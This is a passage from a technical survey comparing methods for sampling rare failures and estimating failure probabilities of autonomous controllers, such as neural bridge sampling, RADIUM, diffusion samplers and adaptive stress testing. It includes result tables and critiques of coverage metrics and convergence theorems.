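One of the six is the artificial problem just described. In the second, MountainCar, a car has to climb out of a valley. Its neural-network controller had been formally proven to always score at least 90 points from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and the controller then scored below 90 about 16 times in a million.

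Two problems involve rockets landing in gusty wind, with 100 disturbance variables. The rockets differ only in the strength of their booster thrusters, and landing more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad counts as a failure. In the last two problems, learned drivers race on random tracks described by 24 variables. Their average scores are almost identical, at 903 and 899. A score of 150 or less counts as a failure.

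The table converts the reported errors into typical relative errors over ten runs. All methods used the same number of simulations. The expected-error column comes from the coin-toss formula for plain Monte Carlo.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain, expected | Plain, reported | Splitting | Bridge without map | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 158% | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
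| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 79% | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 69% | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Attention racer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| World-model racer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 102% | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on every problem. Splitting's errors were 1.4 to 2.6 times larger. With ten runs per method, chance alone can produce a nearly twofold difference in error, so the agreement across six problems is more convincing than the result on any one of them.

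Most of the improvement seems to come from the learned map. Without it, the gradient-based version did worse than splitting on the artificial problem and Rocket 2, and only slightly better on the racers. Adding the map cut the error by a factor of about two to three on every problem except Rocket 1, where it made little difference.

Splitting looks less impressive here than in some of the driving studies. On MountainCar and the two racers, its error was about as large as the formula predicts for plain Monte Carlo, or larger. Sinha and colleagues report that splitting was less accurate than plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar, but the formula suggests that their ten plain Monte Carlo runs were lucky and that the two methods were about equally accurate.

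The comparison also assumes that a simulation with gradients takes the same time as one without. Splitting would need about 1.9 to 6.7 times as many simulations to match neural bridge sampling's accuracy. If computing gradients doubles or triples the time per run, little of that advantage remains on Rocket 2. The racers avoid this extra time because their gradients came from an approximate model.

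### The efficiency guarantee

Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is at most about 2KD/N, where K is the number of stages, N the number of particles and D a measure of how poorly neighbouring stages overlap. Because K grows only with log(1/P), the error multiplied by the amount of computation grows as log(P)², while for plain Monte Carlo it grows as 1/P. The stated gain over plain Monte Carlo is therefore of order 1/(P log(P)²), or about 750 at P = 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants.

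The proof assumes a very large population and moves that mix perfectly at every stage. For the version without the map, keeping the average weight at 0.3 or above limits D to at most 1/0.3, so the relative error should not exceed 22% to 27% on these problems. The measured error was 62% on MountainCar and 95% and 89% on the racers. Those runs were far from meeting the theorem's assumptions, most likely because the particles mixed poorly.

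Neither the theorem nor the table shows whether the method keeps all failure modes. For the racers, the errors measure only the spread between runs, because even two million plain simulations produced only about 50 failures of one driver and 19 of the other. The table would therefore not reveal a mode that all ten runs missed.

Sinha and colleagues plotted the failures in two dimensions. The attention racer's failures formed two groups and the world-model racer's formed one. Rocket 2 failed ten times as often as Rocket 1, but its failures were more alike. An engineer comparing designs would want to know this, but Sinha and colleagues don't report a count of groups across runs or a check against failures from plain simulation.

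### Sampling failures and repairs in turn

Neural bridge sampling finds failures but doesn't change the system. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) introduced a method that also searches for repairs, and RADIUM extends that method to systems that steer by camera images. Both treat repair as a second sampling problem, with one population of disturbances and another of candidate policies, which are versions of the program that chooses the system's actions.

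In terms of the safety margin, RADIUM samples disturbances from

πₜ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−τ s(m(x))), with s(m) = m for m > 0 and s(m) = eᵐ − 1 otherwise.

The factor p(x) gives more weight to likely disturbances, and the other factor gives more weight to dangerous ones. At τ = 1, this second factor is 0.37 for a safe run with margin 1, and it rises to 1 at the edge of failure. Beyond that edge, severity matters little, because the factor stays below 2.72 even for the worst failure. The 2023 version used p(x) exp(−m(x)), which has no such limit, so each further unit of severity multiplied the weight by 2.72.

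The tempering parameter follows a fixed schedule, τ = 1 − exp(−5i/N) in round i of N. It reaches 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds, 0.92 halfway and 0.993 at the end. Since τ never exceeds 1, the result depends on the units of the margin. In the gust example, fewer than 2% of samples from the final target would be failures. Multiplying the margin by 10 would raise the share to about 80% without changing what counts as a failure.

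The disturbances move by the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes

x′ = x + ε ∇log πₜ(x) + √(2ε) z

and then accepts or rejects the proposal. The gradient term pulls the sample towards likely and dangerous disturbances, and the random z lets it explore. Setting the gradient to zero turns this into an ordinary random walk, which is the gradient-free version of RADIUM.

In each round, the program first samples policies that stay close to the original one and perform well, on average, against the current failures. It then samples disturbances that make the new policies fail. At the end, it returns the best policy and the failures that policy is still vulnerable to.

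Dawson and Fan describe their algorithm, RADIUM, as "in the style of a sequential Monte Carlo algorithm", but the published version uses tempering without any reweighting or resampling. It runs parallel Markov chains whose target changes from round to round. Resampling therefore cannot eliminate a failure mode, but the share of samples in each mode changes only when chains cross between modes. About 60% of ordinary gusts start on mode A's side. If the chains stopped crossing early, the final split would stay near 60 to 40 instead of 85 to 15. Without weights, the algorithm also cannot estimate the failure probability.

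Tempering may not have contributed much. Dawson and Fan found that none of the problems in their 2023 paper needed it, and they left adding proper rare-event methods to future work.

### Why repair makes a list of failures stale

The failure distribution depends on the system under test, so every repair changes it. The repair in the gust example that shifts the thresholds to 3.5 and −3 leaves the failure probability unchanged. But if an engineer replays a large sample of the old failures, 71% no longer cause a failure, which looks like a major improvement. The replay misses the new failures because they lie between −3.5 and −3, where there were no old failures.

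For this reason, RADIUM alternates between finding failures and repairing the design. In their 2023 experiments, Dawson and Fan compared each repaired design's cost on its predicted failures with its cost on 100,000 random test cases. In the drone-formation and power-grid problems, two conventional methods appeared to have repaired every predicted failure, but the random cases still contained a long tail of bad outcomes. One method trained on random disturbances, and the other alternated between attack and repair by gradient descent. Alternation is therefore not enough if the search for new failures keeps returning to the same regions.

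### RADIUM's results

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM in 12 environments. Six involve robot search teams, drone formations or power grids. The other six use simulated camera or depth images. Their tasks are driving on a highway or at an intersection, flying a drone past fixed or moving obstacles, and grasping a box or a mug. The disturbances have 4 to 1,280 dimensions.

All methods had the same sample budget in each environment, and each result is an average over four random seeds. To measure robustness, Dawson and colleagues ran every repaired policy on 1,000 new draws from the disturbance model. These draws are independent of the search, so no method could score well just by finding easy failures. But 1,000 draws can easily miss rare failures. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time.

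In the environments without images, the gradient-based version of RADIUM had lower failure rates and costs than the other gradient-based methods, and the gradient-free version did better than a reinforcement-learning search for collisions. Dawson and colleagues report that gradients in these environments reduced cost by up to a factor of 10 and halved the number of iterations in the best cases.

With images, gradient descent did no better than the gradient-free search, possibly because image gradients are unreliable. Both versions of RADIUM produced policies with low failure rates, though gradients helped only on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues credit the low failure rates to the accept-or-reject step, which throws out large jumps caused by bad gradients.

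The comparison favours the gradient version in two ways. Both versions had the same sample budget, but on the drone task each run with gradients took more than four times as long. The gradient version also ended with "quenching", a phase of plain gradient descent that the gradient-free version lacked. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of gradients on sampling.

Dawson and colleagues also tried a repaired highway policy on a real car at one-tenth scale, which steers using a depth camera.

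| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Failures in 20 runs of the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The repair seems to carry over to the real car, though the evidence is much weaker than in simulation. The fivefold reduction is a drop from five failures to one, and a result at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time even if the repair made no difference. The real car also failed far more often than the simulator predicted. If its true failure rate were the simulated 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would be only about 1 in 700.

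### Did anyone measure diversity?

Dawson and colleagues claim that RADIUM predicts "a more diverse, representative set of failure modes" than optimisation does. They measure the failure rates and costs of repaired policies, and infer diversity from robustness. This inference is weak because a policy can become much safer when repair removes one common failure mode. The 2023 comparison with 100,000 random cases is more relevant to diversity, but it shows only whether the predicted failures have costs as high as the worst random ones, so ten copies of one severe failure could pass.

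The populations were also small, with 5 or 10 disturbances at a time in the listed settings for the problems without images. Even ten independent failures would have a 60% chance of missing a mode that accounts for 5% of failures.

Members of the same group later measured diversity directly in *Learning-based Bayesian Inference for Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Parashar, Yin and colleagues, 2024). They grouped the sampled failures into clusters and used the largest squared distance between cluster centres along any one coordinate as their measure of diversity. They compared random sampling with a Langevin sampler close to RADIUM's and with a second version that adds momentum. The ordinary Langevin sampler found a less diverse set of failures than random sampling in two of three tests. The version with momentum found a more diverse set in two, but in the third, which placed obstacles on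 a racetrack, it scored 17 against about 24 for random sampling.

The diversity measure is crude, because two clusters at opposite ends of the space score as well as ten spread between them. Failures were also common in all three tests, which favours random sampling. Still, the results give no reason to assume that following gradients produces diverse failures.

### What the convergence theorem requires

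RADIUM includes a theorem about how fast its Langevin moves reach the target. It requires the cost to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. It also requires the logarithm of the disturbance model to curve downwards by at least a constant c, greater than L, outside some ball of radius R. Under these conditions, the number of moves needed grows roughly as the square of the dimension.

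Contact breaks the first condition. The force on a bumper is zero until it touches another car and then jumps, so no finite L can bound the change in the gradient. Occlusion causes similar jumps in images. When a car moves a millimetre and uncovers another behind it, the depth at a pixel may jump from 10 to 40 metres. Dawson and colleagues blur their scenes to soften such jumps, but they acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice. The moves remain valid without it, because the accept-or-reject step still uses the true target, but they may be very slow.

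The second condition is a problem for anyone looking for several failure modes. A normal disturbance model with variance 1 has curvature c = 1 everywhere, so the theorem requires L below 1. The cost then curves too little to give the target more than one mode. Other disturbance models, such as a uniform distribution with softened edges, allow several modes, but then R is above zero. The bound in Dawson and Fan's appendix contains the factor exp(40LR²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when L and R are both 1. The theorem therefore provides little useful guarantee in the cases for which a tester would choose this method.

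### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has studied learned maps and repair separately. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches for failures in the simpler latent space of a normalizing flow and maps them back to the original space. In an example with two failure modes, ordinary importance sampling drew many samples from the safe region between them, while sampling in the latent space produced samples closer to both.

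A single flow can still fit modes poorly when they lie far apart. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, pass several normal distributions through one shared flow. A repulsion term in the training objective penalises overlap between components, and some draws always come from a broad distribution to help find regions that no component covers. Their method uses tempered targets but needs no gradients of the margin. They report good accuracy on problems with several modes. The broad draws address the remaining weakness of neural bridge sampling, although in many dimensions they too may miss a small, isolated mode.

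In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) start from real failures instead of simulated ones. Operators may have tens of thousands of records of normal operation but only seconds of data from before a failure, so a flexible model easily fits noise instead of a real pattern. Their training method guards against this, and they applied it to Southwest Airlines' 2022 scheduling crisis.

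For repair, *Fail2Progress* (2025) records a robot's real-world failure and generates many varied simulations of it as training data. It uses Stein variational inference, a method that moves a set of samples towards a target while pushing them apart. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) also varies observed failures in a simulator, while keeping the failure mode the same. It repairs the robot in rounds and keeps the training data from all earlier rounds, mixed in equal parts with the original demonstrations, so that the robot does not forget what it has learned.

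An old list of failures is therefore still useful for checking that earlier repairs work, even after it no longer describes how the system fails. However, both robot methods start from failures already observed. They can make a repair work across many versions of a known failure, but finding a failure mode that nobody has observed still requires a search from ordinary conditions.

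## How do other samplers of diverse failures compare?

Several other methods also start from ordinary conditions and aim to find many kinds of failure. They use parallel Markov chains, a trained generative network, an importance sampler that acts at every time step, or a reinforcement-learning agent in place of SMC's reweighted population. The papers often claim that these methods capture many failure modes. This is easiest to check on problems whose modes are known in advance, such as a pendulum that can fall left or right, but only some of the tests use such problems.

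### Two meanings of coverage

The more common measure is the coverage score from the lunar lander study. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of that study, describes a score based on a reference sample of 1,000 true failures from plain Monte Carlo. Each true failure is the centre of a ball that extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the sample. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one of 1,000 generated failures.

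Even a perfect sampler has a coverage of only about 0.97. A ball is empty only if the five failures nearest its centre all come from the reference sample. With equal numbers of reference and generated failures, this happens with probability (½)⁵, or one in 32.

Density measures fidelity as the average number of balls that contain a generated failure, divided by five. A perfect sampler scores about 1. The score falls when generated failures lie where true failures are rare, and it can exceed 1 when they cluster where true failures are most common.

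In the gust example, a sampler that lost mode B would have a density near 1 and a coverage of about 0.84. The drop in coverage is easy to see because B holds 15% of the failures. If B held only 0.5%, losing it would lower coverage by about 0.005, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

Delecki and colleagues used a different measure in their 2023 study of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They lay a grid of n points with spacing g over the disturbance space and find the distance dⱼ from each grid point to the nearest sampled failure. Coverage is then

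C = 1 − (1/n) × (sum over all grid points of min(dⱼ, g)/g).

This metric needs no reference sample, so a tester can compute it for any system. But it measures how much space the failures fill, not whether they match the failure distribution. On a grid of whole-number gusts from −5 to 5, failures that fill the ranges from 3 to 4 and from −3.5 to −4 score 0.32. Adding two gusts that would almost never occur, one at 5 and one at −5, raises the score to 0.50.

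### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with several chains

Neural bridge sampling used Hamiltonian moves within a sequence of stages. Delecki and colleagues instead sample one smoothed version of the failure distribution directly. In terms of the safety margin, it is

π(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−max(m(x), 0)² / (2ε)).

As in neural bridge sampling, the target reduces the weight of safe disturbances only. The smoothing gives the sampler a slope to follow even where the system is safe. Delecki and colleagues found that ε between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well. In the gust example, about two thirds of samples from this target would be failures at ε = 0.01, and about a quarter at ε = 0.1.

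The method does nothing to help a chain cross from one failure mode to another, so it runs 10 to 30 chains of 1,000 samples each from different starting points. For a simulated lunar lander with several isolated failure modes, an optimiser first picked each chain's starting point. The starting points largely determine which modes the chains find. If one start in 20 leads to a particular mode, a run of 30 chains will miss it 21% of the time. The method also does not estimate the probability of failure.

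The test systems were a pendulum with a neural-network controller, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the lander, which fails if it touches down faster than 6 metres per second. Each cell below gives the share of samples that fail, the grid coverage and the running time.

| System | Hamiltonian chains | Particle Gibbs | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98%; 0.75; 22 min | 0.02%; 0.0002; 27 min | 0.3%; 0.024; 2 min |
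| Crosswalk | 78%; 0.020; 40 min | 17%; 10⁻⁵; 40 min | 0.05%; 10⁻⁹; 3 min |
| Lander | 16%; 0.21; 375 min | 0.024%; 0.003; 810 min | 0.003%; 0.000015; 13 min |

Delecki and colleagues report that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the other methods. The failure shares and running times imply a much larger advantage over plain Monte Carlo, about 30-fold for the pendulum and more than 100-fold for the other two systems. The coverage values are harder to interpret because the calculation must have used a simplification that the paper doesn't describe. Even a grid with only two values for each of the pendulum's 50 disturbances would have about 10¹⁵ points.

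On the pendulum, whose two modes are known, the chains found many falls in both directions, but probably in the wrong proportions. The average log-likelihood was −28.1 for positive falls and −17.4 for negative ones, so a typical positive fall was about 44,000 times less likely. The overall average of −24.7 implies that about two thirds of the sampled failures were positive. Plain Monte Carlo, which gives the true proportions, averaged −18.4, which suggests a share nearer a tenth. The wrong proportions would matter to an engineer deciding which failure to fix first, though perhaps not to one looking for different kinds of failure.

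At the crosswalk, the other two methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise. The Hamiltonian chains also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, sometimes walking into a stopped car. Nobody had a complete list of failure modes for this system or the lander, so the results show that the chains found more varied failures than the baselines, but not whether they found every failure mode.

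Particle Gibbs is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. It runs 1,000 particles forward through simulated time and uses the result as one step of a Markov chain. The study is the only one in this section with such a baseline, but it does not test splitting, because Particle Gibbs selects particles as time passes and not at falling thresholds. Here the distance to failure depends on the whole run, so it probably gave little guidance in the early time steps. Particle Gibbs is also a weak baseline, since on the pendulum it found only two failures in 10,000 samples, while plain Monte Carlo, which has no guidance, found 30.

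### Diffusion models trained on near misses

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise. To generate a sample, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. Delecki and colleagues train one to produce disturbances with a requested safety margin, as follows:

1. Draw disturbances from p(x), simulate them and train the network on the results.
2. Request margins between the current threshold and failure, and simulate the disturbances that the network produces.
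3. Set the new threshold so that a fixed share of these samples (30% or 50%) lies at or below it.
4. Train the network on all samples collected so far whose margin is low enough, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The falling thresholds resemble those in adaptive splitting, and the network replaces resampling and Markov chain moves. But the algorithm never uses p(x) after the first population. It has no weights and no accept-or-reject step, so nothing corrects a network that produces one failure mode too often. The tester can discover such an error only by comparing the output with true failures.

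The two baselines were adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples, draws new samples from it and repeats. Simple distributions fit separate modes badly. A single normal distribution fitted to all the failures in the gust example has mean 2.2 and standard deviation 2.5. About 61% of its draws would be safe, and only 1% would land in mode B. Delecki and colleagues gave the method a mixture of two normal distributions.

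All methods used 50,000 simulations on the first two problems below and 100,000 on the others, with five repetitions.

| Problem | Diffusion: samples that fail | Diffusion: density | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage | Stress testing: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-corner toy | 90% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Pendulum | 80% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Intersection | 57% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
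| Lunar lander | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 | no failures found | 0.03 |
| F-16 autopilot | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.002 |

The toy problem and the pendulum each have two equally probable modes. A sampler that kept only one could score at most about 0.5, so the diffusion model's scores show that it kept both. This holds for the toy problem even if coverage was 0.84, as the paper's appendix reports, instead of 0.98. The cross-entropy method scored 0.47 on the pendulum with hardly any variation between runs, as we would expect if it lost one mode every time.

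For the other three problems, coverage measures agreement with the reference sample but does not count modes. The lander's coverage is 0.88, so about 9% of true failures are unmatched beyond what chance would explain. Those failures could be scattered around the edges of known modes or form a separate mode.

Once the network is trained, finding 1,000 more lander failures takes about 1,500 simulations at its 67% failure rate, compared with 1.8 billion for plain Monte Carlo. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses diffusion models into smaller networks, which it uses to help a planner avoid collisions. It compares the smaller networks with the diffusion models that trained them, using the same three measures.

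### A traffic intersection with four scenarios

The model above assumes that every simulation starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by giving the network the vehicles' initial positions and speeds as an extra input. The car under test enters a four-way intersection and meets one other vehicle. The network generates errors in the car's readings of that vehicle's position and speed, and a simulation counts as a failure if the two collide.

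They trained a separate network for each road the other vehicle could arrive from. Their reference sample came from about 770 million plain simulation runs, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

| Other vehicle from | Plain simulations that fail | Diffusion samples that fail | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage | Diffusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21% | 0.80 | no failures found | 16 hours |
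| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 90 hours |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.24 | 31 hours |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 33 hours |

The benefit varies by scenario. In the south scenario, the network's samples fail about 150,000 times as often as ordinary simulations. In the north scenario, they fail only about six times as often, after 90 hours of training. A tester could instead get 1,000 failures there by running 1.3 million ordinary simulations.

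Wang and colleagues conclude that their models achieve high density and coverage in all four scenarios. The west result does not support this, because more than half of the true failures there had no generated failure nearby. The density of 0.87 did not reveal this gap. A tester who trained the network on a new system would not discover such a gap either, because computing coverage requires the collection of true failures that the network is meant to replace.

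Training a network for each road scenario guarantees that the search visits all four, much as the separate thresholds do in directional subset simulation. But engineers chose the four scenarios in advance. The study doesn't list the failure modes within each scenario, so readers can't tell how many the networks found.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) brings weights back into the diffusion method by multiplying the probability of each scenario by exp(βS), where S is a score that should be higher for failures. Tempering uses the same kind of weighting. The weighting raises the failure rate exactly when failures have a higher average weight than safe runs, and it gives the likelihood ratio for importance sampling. This correction is exact for the learned model of the environment, but any error in that model remains.

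### A proposal for every moment

Importance sampling becomes difficult when a simulation involves hundreds of disturbances, because the tester has to design a distribution over all of them at once. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) splits the task into time steps. A small neural network takes the simulation's current state s and outputs a normal distribution q(x|s) for the next disturbance x. The weight of a complete simulation is the product of the ratios p(xₜ|sₜ)/q(xₜ|sₜ) over all its time steps.

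To train the network, the program keeps a set of simulations and repeatedly proposes replacements drawn from the current q. An accept-or-reject test favours probable failures, using the same S-shaped curve as Johansen and colleagues' tempering but with a fixed steepness. The program then adjusts the network to make the accepted simulations more likely. It saves every simulation with its weight and uses all of them in the final probability estimate.

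This design can handle several modes with one simple rule. On the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was leaning, which leads to falls on both sides. Such a rule would work less well for the single gust, where modes A and B require opposite disturbances from the same starting state. A normal distribution would have to spread over the safe gusts in between to cover both.

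The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, as a percentage of a reference estimate from 10 million plain simulations. The third baseline is an earlier importance sampler based on reinforcement learning.

| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
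| Crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 autopilot | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference estimates are uncertain by 4% to 7%, so the new method's error on the pendulum is about as small as this experiment could detect.

The pendulum is again a useful test because its failure modes are known. The cross-entropy method pushed it in only one direction, and its probability estimate was 54% too low, as expected when one of two equally likely modes is missed. The error varied by only five percentage points across ten trials, so a tester without the reference value would have seen consistent estimates and trusted them. The state-dependent method's estimate was within 4% of the reference on average, which it could not have achieved with one mode missing.

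Delecki and colleagues did not compare their method with splitting on these four problems, and nobody else has. As a rough guide, the idealised error formula for splitting predicts a relative error of about 17% to 18%, or an average absolute error of about 14%, with 50,000 simulations and ten moves per particle at each stage. The state-dependent method did better than this on three of the four problems. Real splitting would probably do worse than the formula predicts, because its moves would not produce independent samples.

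### Rewarding stress tests for new failures

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the disturbances at every time step. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crosswalk. The agent receives a penalty for each unusual disturbance and a very large one if the run ends without a failure, so its best strategy is to cause the most likely failure every time.

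Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to address this. When the agent causes a failure, it receives a bonus proportional to the average distance between the new trajectory and the best failures already found. To compute the distance between two trajectories, the program cuts each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the midpoints of matching segments.

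The bonus was tested with two cars approaching a crosswalk and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. Both searches ran for the same number of iterations and returned the requested maximum of 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

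With the ordinary reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian moving towards a car that had already stopped. The bonus revealed two types of failure that might be the driving software's fault. This is direct evidence of more variety, but it comes from a single scenario, and the counts don't measure how probable each type is.

The size of the bonus determines which failure the search finds next. Suppose the search has already found a gust of 3, and it scores each new gust by adding a bonus of γ times its distance from 3 and subtracting a penalty equal to its strength. For γ between about 0.08 and 1, the highest-scoring failure is −3.5, the most likely one in mode B. With a smaller γ the search returns to 3, and with γ above 1 it selects the strongest gust the tester permits.

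In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues rewarded the agent for collisions in which the car broke a set of rules for safe distances and proper responses. Most failures under the ordinary reward were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded failure, and in most failures it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps. Corso and colleagues did not combine this reward with the diversity bonus.

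Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also report finding more varied crosswalk failures by changing the reward. *The Pursuit of Diversity* uses an evolutionary search with two objectives, failure likelihood and diversity. The search found up to 83% more unique failures for a self-driving car agent, and up to 40% more for a parking agent, than an earlier tool that only maximised the number of failures. None of these methods estimates a failure probability.

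### NASA's chains that start at a failure

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses adaptive stress testing only as a first step. Reinforcement learning finds a highly likely failure and a Markov chain starts there, so the chain doesn't need a long search for its first failure. Each move proposes a new disturbance x′ by adding a fresh draw from the disturbance model to the current disturbance x. The chain accepts x′ only if the system still fails and x′ passes the usual Metropolis test on p(x′)/p(x).

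To estimate the failure probability, they run further chains on the distributions

q_θ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β d(x)/ln θ),

where d(x) is the smallest distance to failure during the simulation and θ lies between 0 and 1. Near θ = 0 this is the disturbance model, and near θ = 1 it is the failure distribution. These are the same kind of intermediate distributions as in neural bridge sampling. But instead of passing one population from stage to stage, the program picks values of θ at random and starts a new chain at the known failure for each. The average of −β d(x)/(θ (ln θ)²) over all chains estimates the logarithm of P.

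The first test is a drone that drifts up or down by a random amount in each of five time steps and fails if it drops more than 15 metres. The exact probability of failure is 9.9 × 10⁻¹², which has a natural logarithm of −25.34. After 100,000 training episodes and 10 million further simulations, the estimated logarithm was −25.48, which makes the estimated probability only 13% too low. But the reported standard error in the logarithm was 0.575, so a typical run would be wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

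Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were also too high by 0.7 standard errors on average. Lipkis and Agogino have not explained this bias but expect it to disappear as the number of samples grows. The bias may arise because every chain starts at a failure and its first steps count towards the average, which makes the distances too small.

The method's only baseline was plain Monte Carlo, which would need more than 100 billion simulations to see one such failure. Splitting would be a stronger baseline. The idealised formula gives it an error of about 3% for 10 million simulations, and with only five variables, the moves should mix well enough for the actual error to be fairly close to that.

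The chain would accept fewer of its moves if there were more variables. If the target is a standard normal distribution with five variables, the chain accepts about 31% of them. With the 96 variables of the earlier driving problem, it would accept about four in a million. Smaller steps would fix this, but each would explore less.

Lipkis and Agogino deliberately built several failure paths into the second test. A drone must hover inside a square, but a sign error in its controller creates four diagonal corridors in which it makes no corrections. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures with the same number of simulations, while the new method found a large set of them along the corridors. Lipkis and Agogino note that some imbalance from the reinforcement-learning stage remained. The test was a good opportunity to check for lost modes, but they don't report how many failures the method found in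 each corridor.

These chains also rarely cross between separate modes. In the gust example, only about one in 25 billion proposed moves from a gust of 3 would reach mode B. The method therefore needs a starting failure in every mode, which ordinary adaptive stress testing is unlikely to provide.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Needs gradients | Needs training | Gives a failure probability | How it can miss a mode | Can produce new failures cheaply afterwards |
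|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo | No, but some versions use them | No, except versions with a learned map | Yes | No particle starts towards it, or resampling removes them all | Partly: more moves from the final particles, within the modes already found |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with several chains | Yes | No | No | No chain starts near it | Partly: the chains can continue, but each sample needs many simulation steps with gradients |
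| Diffusion models | No | Yes, up to 90 hours | Not in these studies | Early samples contain nothing like it, or the network fails to reproduce it | Yes, though the share of new samples that fail ranged from 0.5% to 90% |
| State-dependent importance sampling | No | Yes | Yes | The proposal almost never leads there | Yes, with weights |
| Adaptive stress testing with a diversity bonus | No | Yes, or a new tree search | No | The search settles on easier failures, or the bonus is too small | Yes with a trained agent, but they tend to be similar |
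| Chains started by reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | No chain starts in it | Yes, but successive failures resemble each other |

Almost any of these methods can miss a failure mode that is absent from its early samples. Those that train a network can also lose a mode that was in the training data.

The neural bridge sampling study compared splitting with another method, using the same number of simulations for each, but it measured only the error in the failure probability. Of the studies in this section, only the one on Hamiltonian chains included a form of sequential Monte Carlo, Particle Gibbs. Delecki and colleagues argue in the diffusion paper that splitting works poorly in high dimensions, but they did not test it in their experiments.

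The two-corner toy problem in the diffusion study comes from the neural bridge sampling study, where splitting estimated its failure probability with a typical error of 13%. The diffusion study reports coverage on the same problem but no failure probability. The problem has two variables, two known modes and an exact answer, so a useful comparison of the two methods on both coverage and failure probability would take minutes. A tester would still want the same comparison on a problem with many variables and several known modes, which none of these papers provides for splitting.

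## How do samples become a list of distinct failure modes?

A sampler might return a thousand simulations, but an engineer wants a short list of the ways the system fails. To produce that list, the tester needs a rule for grouping failures, and different reasonable rules give different lists.

### Grouping by disturbance, trajectory or cause

Suppose the vehicle from the gust example drives for ten time steps and meets wind in only one of them. A sampler returns five failures:

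| Failure | Gust | Time step |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3.1 (to the right) | 2 |
| b | 3.2 (to the right) | 2 |
| c | 3.1 (to the right) | 7 |
| d | −3.6 (to the left) | 2 |
| e | −3.6 (to the left) | 7 |

Each disturbance is a list of ten numbers, nine of them zero. The tester could use a simple rule to group failures: link any two whose disturbances are less than a chosen distance apart, then put all failures connected by links into one group. The tester could also group failures by trajectory, for example by the side on which the vehicle leaves its lane, or by cause, which we assume is a steering motor too weak in both directions.

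| Rule | Groups | Number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances less than 1 apart | ab, c, d, e | 4 |
| Disturbances less than 4.5 apart | abc, d, e | 3 |
| Disturbances less than 5 apart | abcde | 1 |
| Same side of the lane | abc, de | 2 |
| Same defect | abcde | 1 |

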